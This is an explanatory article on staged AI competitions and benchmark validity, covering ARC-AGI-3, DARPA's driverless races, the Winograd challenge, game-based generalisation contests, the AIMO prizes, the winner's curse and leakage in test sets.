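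Constantin also criticises a comparison that spread widely in the press, including at her own publication, The Next Web. It set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had the adapter. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

But the conclusion in her title is too strong. OpenAI had given Sol the same two kinds of help in July, and Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones. If the software alone explained Astra's score, Sol should have come much closer to it. Astra's score came from both a much better model and an adapter that made a large difference.

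The pattern repeated in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra used the adapter to become the first model to score 100% but scored 70.3% without it. Gemini 4 Argon's gap was wider, at almost 48 points. The models' ranking can therefore depend on the setup. Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, but it has no adapter score to compare with Astra's 100%.

Which score to use depends on the question. The adapter result is better evidence of what a model can do, because nobody would choose to use a system that forgets its own reasoning after every move. The standard result is better evidence of how well a model copes when it has to decide for itself what to write down, which is a real ability but a narrower one than the foundation set out to measure. The standard harness has the practical advantage that it still separates the leading models, whose adapter scores are all too close to 100% to tell them apart.

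By the foundation's criterion, an AI beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human efficiency, on average, in private games it has never seen. If the adapter is allowed, Astra did that in September, less than six months after the launch, whereas ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. The foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI, which is consistent with its view that each benchmark measures only the gap that remains at the time.

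### ARC-AGI-4

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will focus on what the organisers call the invention gap: tasks that require a new idea rather than just known ones. They say AI can now work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally, and cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. In their view, this draws on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring.

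Invention will be harder to test than any of these. The earlier versions all relied on tasks that ordinary people could solve in minutes and a computer could mark automatically. Few people invent anything in 20 minutes, and automatic marking requires specifying in advance what counts as a good answer. Until the new version is ready, the $700,000 carried over for ARC-AGI-3 gives open-source teams a reason to keep working on it.

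## How have other staged competitions fared?

GoodAI never repeated its failed round, whereas the ARC Prize has run every year since 2024. Some other staged contests also ended after a failure, while others continued. Some lost much of their purpose when systems that had never entered passed the test. How the contests fared depended partly on the difficulty of the tasks, but also on what the organisers counted as success and whether teams could learn enough from a failure to do better the next time.

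### DARPA's driverless races

DARPA could judge its races without a theory of intelligence. The winner was the driverless vehicle that completed a long off-road course fastest within the time limit. DARPA gave the teams the exact route only two hours before the start, which served the same purpose as a hidden test set.

In March 2004, 15 vehicles set off into the Mojave Desert in a DARPA race for a $1 million prize. None finished, and the best covered less than eight miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held the race again in October 2005 with 23 vehicles. Five completed the 132-mile course, as Mani recounted in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges* (2021). Stanford University's car, Stanley, won the $2 million, and Carnegie Mellon University's vehicles came second and third.

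Repeating the race so soon probably helped a good deal, because many teams still had their vehicles and each could see how far its own had gone and what had stopped it. All but one of the 2005 starters went farther than the best vehicle of 2004.

The third stage, in 2007, was a 60-mile urban course where vehicles had to merge with other traffic and obey the rules of the road. Eleven started and six finished, and Carnegie Mellon's converted Chevrolet Tahoe took first place.

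A clear threshold also prevented arguments about what counted, since Stanley did all of its own driving. In the 1990s, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle called Navlab 5 had crossed the United States, a trip Mani lists as a significant milestone. But a person worked the pedals while the computer steered, so people could disagree about how much of the driving the machine had done.

Ordinary use took much longer. Google started a driverless car project in 2009 and hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. Those hires are better evidence that a contest influenced later work than most organisers can offer. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 13 years after the urban race. A year later, Mani wrote that no mass-produced vehicle had yet attempted sustained driving at the highest level of automation, at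 which a car needs no steering wheel or pedals.

One reason for the delay is that a short course provides almost no information about rare accidents. Mani reports 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles travelled on US roads in 2018, or about one every 88 million miles. A driverless car that killed someone every 60,000 miles would be more than a thousand times as dangerous as the average vehicle, yet it would complete a 60-mile course without killing anyone 999 times out of 1,000. The races showed that a car could drive itself, but no race of that length could have measured engineers' later progress in making it safe.

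### A test of common sense

The Winograd Schema Challenge also had a clear threshold, but it was meant to measure something much less visible. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and named it after Terry Winograd, who wrote an early language program. In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the machine has to say what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque expected that a machine would need to know something about objects and containers to get both versions right, because the sentences are otherwise identical.

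The Winograd Schema Challenge took place in New York in July 2016 and was meant to have two rounds. The first used pronoun problems adapted from books. Entrants needed to score 90% to reach the second, which would have used Levesque's paired sentences. Only four contestants entered and the best score was 58%, so the organisers awarded no prize and cancelled the second round. They did not hold the contest again.

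By the end of 2019, a language model had reached the threshold anyway. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained it on tens of thousands of similar sentences, and it answered about 90% of Levesque's published problems correctly. They also built a larger set of problems and filtered out those in which associations between words gave away the answer. The model scored about 79% on this set, while people scored 94%. Much of its success on the original problems may therefore have come from such associations, and it was a narrow system trained for one type of question.

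Machines reached 90% accuracy before they had the common sense that score was meant to show. The weakness lay in Levesque's assumption that pronouns of this kind were too hard to resolve without common sense, so a hidden test set would not have helped. Today's models have far more common sense than those of 2019, but the original sentences are too easy to show the difference.

### Two contests on generalisation

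In 2018 and 2019, several organisers tested whether agents could apply what they had learned to unfamiliar situations, a question close to GoodAI's. OpenAI used the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. Entrants could train their agents on levels from the original games, and OpenAI then tested the agents on levels made by its own staff and outside designers.

OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) reports that 923 teams registered and 229 submitted agents over two months. During the contest, teams could see their scores on five test levels and watch a video of their agent on one of them. This made the contest easier to follow but let teams tune their agents to those five levels. OpenAI therefore tested the top ten entries on 11 new levels, three times each. The ranking changed only slightly, which suggests that the leaders had not merely tuned their agents to the first five.

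After two months of work by 229 teams, the winning team, Dharmaraja, scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000. That was 15% higher than the 4,070 scored by OpenAI's best sample agent, which used an existing learning algorithm. The top entries were mostly tuned or extended versions of algorithms that OpenAI had supplied.

The contest was meant to test how well agents could use previous experience, but an agent without any came second, within about 5% of the winner's score. The winner, Dharmaraja, trained its agent on the original levels first and then adapted it to each new one, as the organisers had intended. The runner-up, a team called mistake, trained its agent on each test level from scratch and scored 4,446. Its agent did worse when the team also trained it on the original levels.

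GoodAI's first condition for gradual learning addressed this difficulty by comparing an agent's progress with and without earlier tasks. OpenAI's results allow a rough comparison of this kind for one of its own sample agents, which scored 3,498 from scratch and 3,843 with earlier training, an improvement of only 10%. OpenAI planned another contest within a few months and hoped more unusual methods would do well in it, but it did not continue the series.

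Unity, which makes a widely used game engine, opened its Obstacle Tower Challenge in February 2019. An agent had to find keys and solve puzzles to climb a tower of up to 100 floors. The software generated each tower from a set of rules, so Unity could give entrants 100 towers for training and test their agents on five they had not seen.

Unity's Obstacle Tower Challenge had two rounds over six months and received nearly 3,000 agents. Unity had found beforehand that standard learning algorithms climbed about three floors on average, while people with no experience of video games climbed 15. The winning agent, built by Alex Nichol, averaged 19.4 floors. Nichol first trained it to imitate recordings of human play and then let it improve through trial and error.

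This was a large improvement, and the best agent beat human beginners. But all the towers followed the same rules, and Unity called what it had tested "weak generalization". It had also tried a harder version, in which the test tower had textures, shapes and lighting that the agent had never seen. Its own agents did so badly there that Unity left this version out of the contest. This kept scores from clustering near the bottom, but it left untested the more interesting question of whether agents could handle a tower that looked unfamiliar. Unity thought the harder version could be a better measure of progress, since people adapt easily to such changes.

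Unity released the software when the contest ended, with four fifths of the tower still unclimbed. It left further work to other researchers and did not run the contest again.

### Testing machines like animals

The Animal-AI Olympics of 2019 came closer to the harder kind of generalisation. Its organisers rebuilt animal psychology experiments in a simulated arena where an agent looks for food. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) described the abilities involved as a natural stepping stone toward more complex, human-like intelligence. Many animals, for example, can infer where food is by ruling out the places where it isn't.

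The tests fell into ten categories, starting with finding food and choosing between amounts of it. Later ones covered object permanence (understanding that something out of sight still exists), a sense of number, and causal reasoning. According to GoodAI's *Animal olympics results*, entrants received only the category names and short descriptions. During the contest, they could test an agent on 300 representative problems, but saw only its score in each category.

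This arrangement gave entrants useful information without showing them what to program. A team could see that its agent was bad at object permanence, but not which problem it had failed or how. Separate scores like these would have made GoodAI's own challenge more informative.

The contest drew more than 60 entries, and a team called Trrrrr won. It had no pass mark, so the results were a profile of strengths and weaknesses. Several of the organisers later gave tasks from the same arena to 52 children aged six to ten and compared their results with those of 30 agents, including the two best entries from 2019. Children and agents did about equally well on simple navigation, and both found tool use hard. The agents were far worse at taking detours, finding food by elimination and keeping track of hidden objects.

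Researchers have continued to use the arena. In 2024, a team that included Lucy Cheke, one of the original organisers, let language models that can process images control the agent. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro completed some of the tasks without special training, but children did better. Those models are now more than two years old, so the result is weak evidence of what today's systems could do. The separate categories were useful because they let researchers compare a new type of AI with children and with the old entrants, ability by ability, even though nobody had designed the test for language models.

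### When doing nothing wins

The REAL (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning) robots contest, also held in 2019, required considerably more abilities at once. A simulated robot arm first had time to interact with objects on a table without an assigned goal. The organisers then gave it goals, such as moving the objects into a particular arrangement. To achieve them, the robot had to learn to recognise objects, predict the effects of its movements, develop reliable skills and plan with them.

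158 people signed up, but fewer than 20 teams appeared on the leaderboard after the first round. The organisers had planned to admit only the top 20 to the second round, but they admitted everyone with a valid entry.

The robots with the best score, 0.235, stood still. In many of the test goals, some objects were already where they should be, so a robot that touched nothing did better than one that moved them out of place. Random movement scored about 0.1. One team's robot had learned something and scored 0.134, but the result came in after the deadline and would have ranked below the robots that stood still.

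The tasks were too hard for the entrants, and the scoring added to the problem. A robot that learned to move one object reliably but occasionally displaced another could score lower than if it had stood still. The organisers could have subtracted the score for standing still, so that zero meant no progress and any improvement gave a positive score.

The second round's stricter rules excluded, among other things, a type of pre-trained vision model that one team had relied on. That team asked the organisers to keep the old rules, since nobody had beaten the motionless robot even under those. The organisers agreed that the challenge was too hard but thought going back would be unfair to teams that had prepared for the stricter version, so they ranked entries under the old and new rules separately. They had also hoped to award travel grants as prizes but could not. Making a stage harder before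 anyone has passed the one below it loses the main benefit of having stages.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

The AIMO Prize has done much better at keeping entrants interested. Besides its $5 million grand prize, it has offered smaller progress prizes in 2024, 2025 and 2026, each for a contest with 50 hidden problems. The answers are whole numbers, so a computer can mark them.

ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* reports that 1,161 teams entered the first contest, which Numina won with 29 correct answers, receiving $131,072. A team from NVIDIA won the next contest with 34 correct answers and received $262,144. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes the team passing work between the United States, Europe and Armenia so that someone was always improving the model. The problems became harder each time, so the scores understate how much the programs improved.

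The problems in the 2026 contest went up to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for secondary-school students. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of teams at more than 4,000. The contest offered an extra prize of about $1.5 million for 47 correct answers. *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026), a talk by one of the entrants, reports that nobody reached that score.

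The models came closer than this suggests. Nakago found that if an openly available model made 20 attempts at each problem, its attempts included the right answer for at least 47 problems. The hard part was choosing the right answer. Most teams let a model solve each problem several times and submitted the most common answer, which works only if the most common answer is right. If a model gets a problem right 30% of the time but makes one particular mistake 50% of the time, a vote among a hundred attempts will almost always pick the mistake, so voting does worse than a single attempt.

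Luck also affected the ranking. A program received the problems one at a time in random order and had to divide five hours among them without access to the later ones. According to Nakago, programs designed to gamble on quick answers had lower average scores, but their scores varied more. He estimated that if 200 teams submitted such a program, about four would reach 45. Each team would have only a 2% chance of doing so, but the chance that at least one succeeded would be 98%. A team with a better but steadier program would probably lose to one of them.

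The winning score in such a contest is therefore a poor measure of the winner's typical ability. Nakago suggested showing programs all the problems at the start so they could plan their time. The organisers could also run the leading programs several times and average the results, as OpenAI did with Sonic, but this would require many more hidden problems or more computing.

During these contests, other systems reached the standard for the grand prize. Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) reported in July that models from Google and OpenAI had become the first to cross the IMO's gold-medal threshold. The models were ineligible for the AIMO Prize, which requires a publicly shared model. Al Bayan's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يحقق العلامة الكاملة لأول مرة في أصعب مسابقة رياضيات عالمية* (2026) reported that a year later an AI system scored 42 out of 42.

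Open models were not far behind. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that officially took part in the 2026 IMO and scored 30 points, one more than it needed for gold. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The system wrote proofs, had copies of the model check them, and revised the best ones. Igor Gitman, one of its developers, was also on the NVIDIA team that won the 2025 progress prize.

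NVIDIA has released the models, data and code, so the system seems to meet the spirit of the grand prize. But the prize requires an approved contest, so it is unclear whether the system qualifies. It is also unclear whether AIMO has paid out the $5 million.

The progress prizes and the grand prize tested rather different things. Entries to the 2026 progress contest ran on a single high-end graphics processor for five hours, or six minutes per problem. Moshkov and colleagues used 1,464 processor-hours on faster hardware to find their six proofs, about 244 per problem. The IMO also requires complete proofs, whereas a progress-prize entry needs only the right number. The team's checking software estimated a total of about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave, because it accepted parts of proofs that the graders rejected, a weakness that a contest marking only final answers cannot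 detect.

AIMO has started to test for it. In June, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest in which experts grade proofs for six olympiad-style problems. The contest admits only a few families of models whose developers also publish how they trained them.

In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, the organisers change the numbers in a problem, such as the side lengths of a triangle, and entrants must predict from a model's internal workings whether it will still solve most of the new versions. Štefánik and colleagues report that two simple methods were right 58% and 69% of the time on a sample, compared with 50% for guessing. Entries closed on 25 October.

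### Passed, abandoned or overtaken

| Series | Entrants | Best result in the contest | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DARPA races, 2004 to 2007 | 15, 23 and 11 vehicles at the start | Five finishers in 2005, six in 2007 | Commercial development; public taxi service in 2020 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge, 2016 | 4 contestants | 58%; 90% needed for round two | Abandoned; language models reached about 90% by 2019 |
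| Retro Contest, 2018 | 229 of 923 registered teams | 4,692 of 10,000 | Not continued |
| Obstacle Tower, 2019 | Nearly 3,000 submitted agents | 19.4 of 100 floors | Not continued; software released |
| Animal-AI Olympics, 2019 | Over 60 entries | No pass mark | Researchers still use the arena |
| REAL robots, 2019, round one | Under 20 teams from 158 sign-ups | 0.235, by standing still | Harder second round |
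| AIMO progress prizes, 2024 to 2026 | From 1,161 to over 4,000 teams | Below 47 of 50 | Still running; outside systems reached IMO gold in 2025 |

Only the DARPA races had entrants who passed the threshold the organisers had set for the contest itself. DARPA had an unusual advantage because it wanted vehicles that could complete a difficult course, and it could test this directly. The other organisers wanted systems with common sense or the ability to generalise, and had to use a smaller task as a proxy.

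Language models overtook the Winograd contest after it had closed, and AIMO while it was still running. This has affected AIMO less because its purpose is to encourage open models as well as to find out whether a machine can win gold. Machines can now win gold, but open models still need to become cheaper and more reliable. The ARC Prize is in much the same position.

The results of the Retro Contest and Obstacle Tower record what a few hundred teams could do in 2018 and 2019, but without new scores from OpenAI or Unity, nobody can tell from these contests how much agents have improved since.

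The series also differed in the share of entrants who submitted anything. About 25% of the teams registered for the Retro Contest did so, compared with fewer than 13 for every 100 people signed up for REAL robots and fewer than three per 100 for the first round of the General AI Challenge. The comparison is rough because the counts mix teams with individuals. OpenAI, however, had supplied sample agents that already scored reasonably well and a leaderboard that showed small improvements, while REAL entrants could not outscore a motionless robot and GoodAI's entrants had no leaderboard.

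## What does a score in a staged challenge measure?

The organisers of a staged challenge can observe only scores, but they usually want to draw a conclusion about an ability. If a program passes a stage on gradual learning, they infer that it can learn gradually. This inference can be completely wrong, as it was when robots that stood still got the best score in the REAL contest.

Psychologists have the same difficulty with traits such as intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is their term for how well a score reflects what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models by dividing a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric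 is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. A model can reason well and still lose marks, for example by making an arithmetic error.

No single check establishes construct validity. For a test of gradual learning, organisers could check whether the tasks cover the main ways of reusing a skill (content validity), whether agents with high scores also do well on other tests of gradual learning (convergent validity), and whether the scores merely reflect something else, such as computing power (discriminant validity). They could also check whether the winners go on to learn later skills faster (predictive validity). Predictive validity matters most for a series whose stages are supposed to lead to general AI.

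Agreement between tests is weaker evidence of an underlying ability in language models than it seems. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks. Statistical methods that look for an underlying ability in the scores may therefore find little more than model size.

Many benchmark designers don't address validity. Bean and 28 other reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Most designers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The definition of general AI, which organisers need in order to measure progress toward it, is especially contested.

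### How the inference fails

A program may solve a task without the ability the task is meant to measure. In the 2025 preview contest for ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs came first with 12.58%, using a program that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. The runner-up's program mapped the screens it had already seen. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, both programs explored as many actions as possible to find a winning combination by chance. Their scores are therefore poor evidence of the planning and goal-setting that the games are supposed to test.

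Designers usually guard against shortcuts by checking how well a very simple program does. The ARC Prize Foundation, for instance, mapped the possible states of its games and calculated that random play would win the first level of one game once in 355 attempts. But designers can only rule out the shortcuts they think of, and the designers of the Winograd challenge did not foresee how well a language model could do by using word associations.

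A low score can also mislead, because a system can have the ability and fail for another reason. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning. The foundation had rejected this explanation because a harness took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to near-perfect play on one game without changing the format in which the model received the screens. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the harness let the model write code to extract and transform information from earlier screens, which may have helped it perceive the game as well as plan.

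The knowledge may also have come from the entry's designers. Organisers can guard against this by using hidden tasks that differ from the public ones. The foundation hired researchers to write harnesses for three public games, then tried the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. The harnesses helped enormously on some games and not at all on others. Such a test can detect knowledge of particular games but not knowledge of the type of test, because advice on how to explore an unfamiliar grid game will help on every hidden game, however much the games differ. GoodAI's scrambler had a similar purpose, but an organiser can't remove every regularity that a programmer might exploit without making the tasks impossible to learn.

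A model's training data may also have included the test questions. Models did significantly worse on new questions that researchers wrote to resemble those in GSM8K, and Bean and colleagues think the likely reason is that the original questions were in the training data. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that many models similarly did worse on the semi-private ARC puzzles than on the public ones.

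A hidden test set prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't prevent training on millions of close copies of the tasks. It also becomes less reliable with use, because teams can learn from each reported score whether their latest change helped on those particular tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) discusses ARC as an example of this gradual loss of reliability, and reports that organisers had released about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

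Finally, a score measures the model and the harness together. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per task. With a harness from the company Poetiq, which makes the model check and revise its answers, it scored 54% at $31 per task. The higher score therefore reflects Poetiq's software and a budget 38 times as large, as well as the model.

Organisers can separate these contributions by holding one of them constant. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on industrial maintenance in which every team had to use the same language model. In one track, teams could change only how the system planned its work, and in the other only how it carried out a given plan. Differences in the scores therefore came mainly from the teams' software. But the results come from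 one model, and a stronger one might not need the same help. If organisers hold the harness constant instead, it can suit one company's model better than another's, as OpenAI complained.

### Skill, learning speed and cost

Even a valid test can rank systems in different ways, depending on what it counts. Suppose two invented systems learn a set of new games:

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
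| Success rate after 1,000 attempts per game | 70% | 90% |
| Attempts needed to reach 60% | 10 | 200 |
| Cost per attempt | $5 | $0.10 |
| Cost of reaching 60% | $50 | $20 |

B ends up more skilled and is the cheaper way to reach 60%, so a company that wanted the games played well would choose B. But A learns 20 times as fast, measured by number of attempts. By Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, A would be ahead if the two started with the same knowledge.

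ARC-AGI-3's score combines learning speed and skill by counting every action a player takes, whether to explore the game or to carry out a plan. An agent that explores for 20 actions and then plays perfectly for 20 gets the same score as one that understands the game after 5 but plays clumsily for 35. The foundation also reports the cost of each run but leaves it out of the score.

When organisers combine several measures, the weights can decide the winner. In the maintenance contest, execution counted for 60% of the final score and planning for 40%, and the runner-up would have won if the two tracks had counted equally. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of the track weights and the scale of one small component, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

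### Worked example 1: a failure at 25% and a failure at 2%

Suppose a prize goes only to an agent that completes a whole curriculum. If one agent completes 25% of it and another completes 2%, both get the same official result, a fail, although the first got more than twelve times as far.

The loss is greater over a series. If the best agent reaches 2%, 25%, 60%, 95% and 100% in five successive rounds, the prize record shows four failures followed by a pass. Someone who saw only that record would conclude that nothing happened for four rounds and a breakthrough came in the fifth. Publishing the percentages solves this, but a score of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of the work is done. The early tasks in a curriculum are supposed to be easier, so the remaining 75% may take far more than three times as much work as the first 25%.

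A threshold also makes small differences look important. On 120 tasks, a pass mark of 85% requires 102 correct answers. A program that would solve 83% of such tasks in the long run has about a one in three chance of passing, because the organisers may happen to choose more of the tasks it can solve.

### Worked example 2: the luckiest of 100 entrants

Suppose an entrant's true success rate is 50%, meaning it would solve half of an unlimited supply of similar tasks. On a test of 120 tasks, its score will usually be a little above or below this. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the difference, is

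√(0.5 × 0.5 / 120) ≈ 0.046,

or about 4.6 percentage points.

Now suppose 100 entrants all have a true rate of 50% and their luck is independent. The highest of 100 such scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true rate. The expected winning score is therefore

50% + 2.5 × 4.6 ≈ 61%,

even though the winner is no better than anyone else. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It doesn't require cheating or even tuning, although a single team that submits many versions of its program and keeps the best one benefits from the same effect.

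A second hidden set corrects the error if the organisers use it to retest only the winner. The winner's luck on the first set doesn't affect its score on the new tasks, so its expected score returns to 50%. But if they retest all 100 entrants and report the highest new score, they can expect about 61% again. If they retest only the top five and report the best new score, they can expect about 55%. If the organisers use a hidden set to choose the winner, they therefore can't also use it to get an unbiased estimate of how good the winner is.

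Real entrants face the same tasks and often copy one another, so their luck is only partly independent. If half of the random variation in scores were common to all 100 entrants, the expected winning score would fall to about 58%, because shared luck raises or lowers everyone's score together. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) compared eight versions of a language-model setup using a total of 64 questions. The best score was about 3 points too high on average when all eight versions answered the same 64 questions, and about 19 points too high when each answered its own eight. Part of the difference is due to testing each version on so few questions in the second case.

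The inflation is smaller on large public leaderboards, but it still matters when the leaders are close. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate it at 0.09 to 3.86 points for the top score on 14 language-model benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, they estimate that the leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. They also show that halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

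Luck of this size can't explain why the winning ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 24% to 91% in a year. But it could decide the order of two entrants a few points apart, and the prize money often depends on that order.

### Overfitting in Kaggle contests

A score reflects overfitting as well as luck when teams use their reported scores to tune a program to one set of test items. Kaggle guards against this by dividing the test items into two parts. Teams see their scores on the public part during the contest, and the private part determines the final ranking.

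*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They found surprisingly little overfitting. Programs that improved on the public part generally improved on the private part too. In contests scored by accuracy, the likely effect of overfitting was usually below one percentage point, even among the top entries. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or had not divided the items at random.

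This is reassuring for ordinary machine-learning contests, but it doesn't carry over easily to general AI. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least about 10,000 test examples, whereas the ARC-AGI-2 contest used hidden sets of 120 puzzles. Kaggle's two parts also normally contain the same kind of item, so a program can do equally well on both and still fail on new kinds of tasks, which general AI is supposed to handle. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that such changes in the data might be a more pressing problem than repeated use of a test set.

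Later evidence supports this. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports an average gap between public and private scores of 5 to 10% of the range of public scores. Some of this gap is due to chance, so it doesn't directly measure overfitting. The gap can be much larger when conditions change. In a contest to forecast Walmart's sales, many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because sales had risen every June for five years. But sales didn't rise in the June used for the private scores. Some of the top 100 teams fell far down the rankings, while other teams that hadn't raised their forecasts this way climbed thousands of places.

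The maintenance contest is closer to general AI contests in size, with 11 public scenarios and 11 hidden ones about unfamiliar types of equipment. On the planning track, the average score was 11 points lower on the hidden scenarios, but teams that did well on one set tended to do well on the other (a rank correlation of 0.69). On the execution track, the correlation was -0.13. With only 13 teams, that result is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a moderate positive one, so Patel and colleagues go too far in concluding that the public execution scores contained no information about hidden performance. The result does show that 11 scenarios are too few to rank teams reliably.

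### Who are the humans?

Organisers often express an AI's score relative to people, so its meaning depends on which people they tested and how. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and giving them the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. Evaluators who follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and how their test conditions differed from the AI's.

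Few reports give this much detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) describes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those, one mentioned a time limit and another mentioned the screen resolution.

The ARC Prize Foundation gives much more information, but its claim that people solve 100% of the tasks combines results from different people. Two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, 100% means that at least two people solved each puzzle, while the average test-taker scored 60%, as The Decoder reports. A system that scored 75% on ARC-AGI-2 would therefore be well below "human level" if that means 100%, but well above it if that means the average test-taker's score.

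The human score on ARC-AGI-3 is 100% because a game could be included only if at least two of its ten testers completed it, and designers had to revise any that fell short. If exactly two of the ten testers solved each game, the average tester would solve only 20% of the games they tried, and the foundation could still report that humans solve them all. The actual average was higher, since six or more people solved many of the games.

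The baseline for efficiency also leaves out the people who got stuck. Suppose four of ten testers complete a level, in 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. The third best sets the baseline at 40, and the six who failed don't affect it. An AI that needs 40 actions gets 100% for a level that most people failed. All the testers also had to be able to get to the test centre in San Francisco, and the foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort. These choices are reasonable for showing that ordinary people can solve the games, but not for estimating how well a typical adult would do.

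A task that people find easy can also be very hard for a learner without human assumptions. A grid of three by three cells, each black or white, can show 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, different pictures. A rule that sorts them into "yes" and "no" can treat each picture either way, so there are 2<sup>512</sup> possible rules. After a learner sees the right answers for ten different pictures, 2<sup>502</sup> rules still fit. Exactly half of these give "yes" for any new picture, so a learner with no preference among them can only guess.

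A person who notices that all the "yes" pictures are symmetrical will try symmetry first and may be right immediately. That person started with a better idea of which rules are likely, rather than extracting more information from the ten examples. ARC's designers try to allow for this by using only core-knowledge ideas, which children usually acquire before the age of four. The public training puzzles are supposed to expose AI systems to the same ideas. A fast learner may still fail because it lacks one of them, and success may depend more on a system's assumptions than on how fast it learns.

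## Do staged challenges track progress better than single benchmarks?

Most stages of a staged challenge contain a benchmark, so the useful comparison is between a series that holds scheduled contests and periodically replaces its test, and a fixed test that researchers can run on a new model at any time. Six things matter for tracking progress: the range of ability a test covers between floor and saturation, its resistance to contamination (test material getting into a model's training data), whether scores from different years are comparable, how soon results appear, what they cost, and whether the strongest systems take part.

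Some evaluators have tried to avoid pass marks and successive versions by placing all systems on one continuous scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, bases its scale on the length of tasks that systems can complete, and the research group Epoch AI builds its scale by combining many benchmarks.

### Why competitions can be more rigorous

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that competitions are the best way to test generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They wrote the paper at Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but their argument is serious.

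In traditional machine learning, developers train a program on one part of a dataset and test it on another, which shows how well it handles more data of the same kind. Sculley and colleagues think the important question for generative AI is how well it handles tasks unlike any it has seen. This is hard to test because these models train on enormous amounts of text. Every major language model they tried had detailed knowledge of Kaggle's standard test datasets.

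Leakage, meaning any flaw that gives a system information it shouldn't have, can be subtle. In a Kaggle contest on detecting extraterrestrial signals, the organisers added artificial signals to real radio recordings. Their software stored the artificial signals with less numerical precision than the recordings, and a program could tell from this difference alone which files contained a signal.

Since leaks are so hard to rule out, Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model over the internet. Competitions can run entries offline, and can use tasks or answers that didn't exist when the teams built their programs:

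- In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before laboratories had determined them. The organisers scored the predictions months later, using newly published results.
- For the AIMO contests, mathematicians wrote new problems.
- The Konwinski Prize froze the submitted models for three months, then tested them on software problems that people had reported in the meantime.

The protein contest and the Konwinski Prize are more secure than a benchmark with a hidden test set, because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody knew. A hidden set stays secret only if everyone who handles it is careful, including the companies whose models receive the questions.

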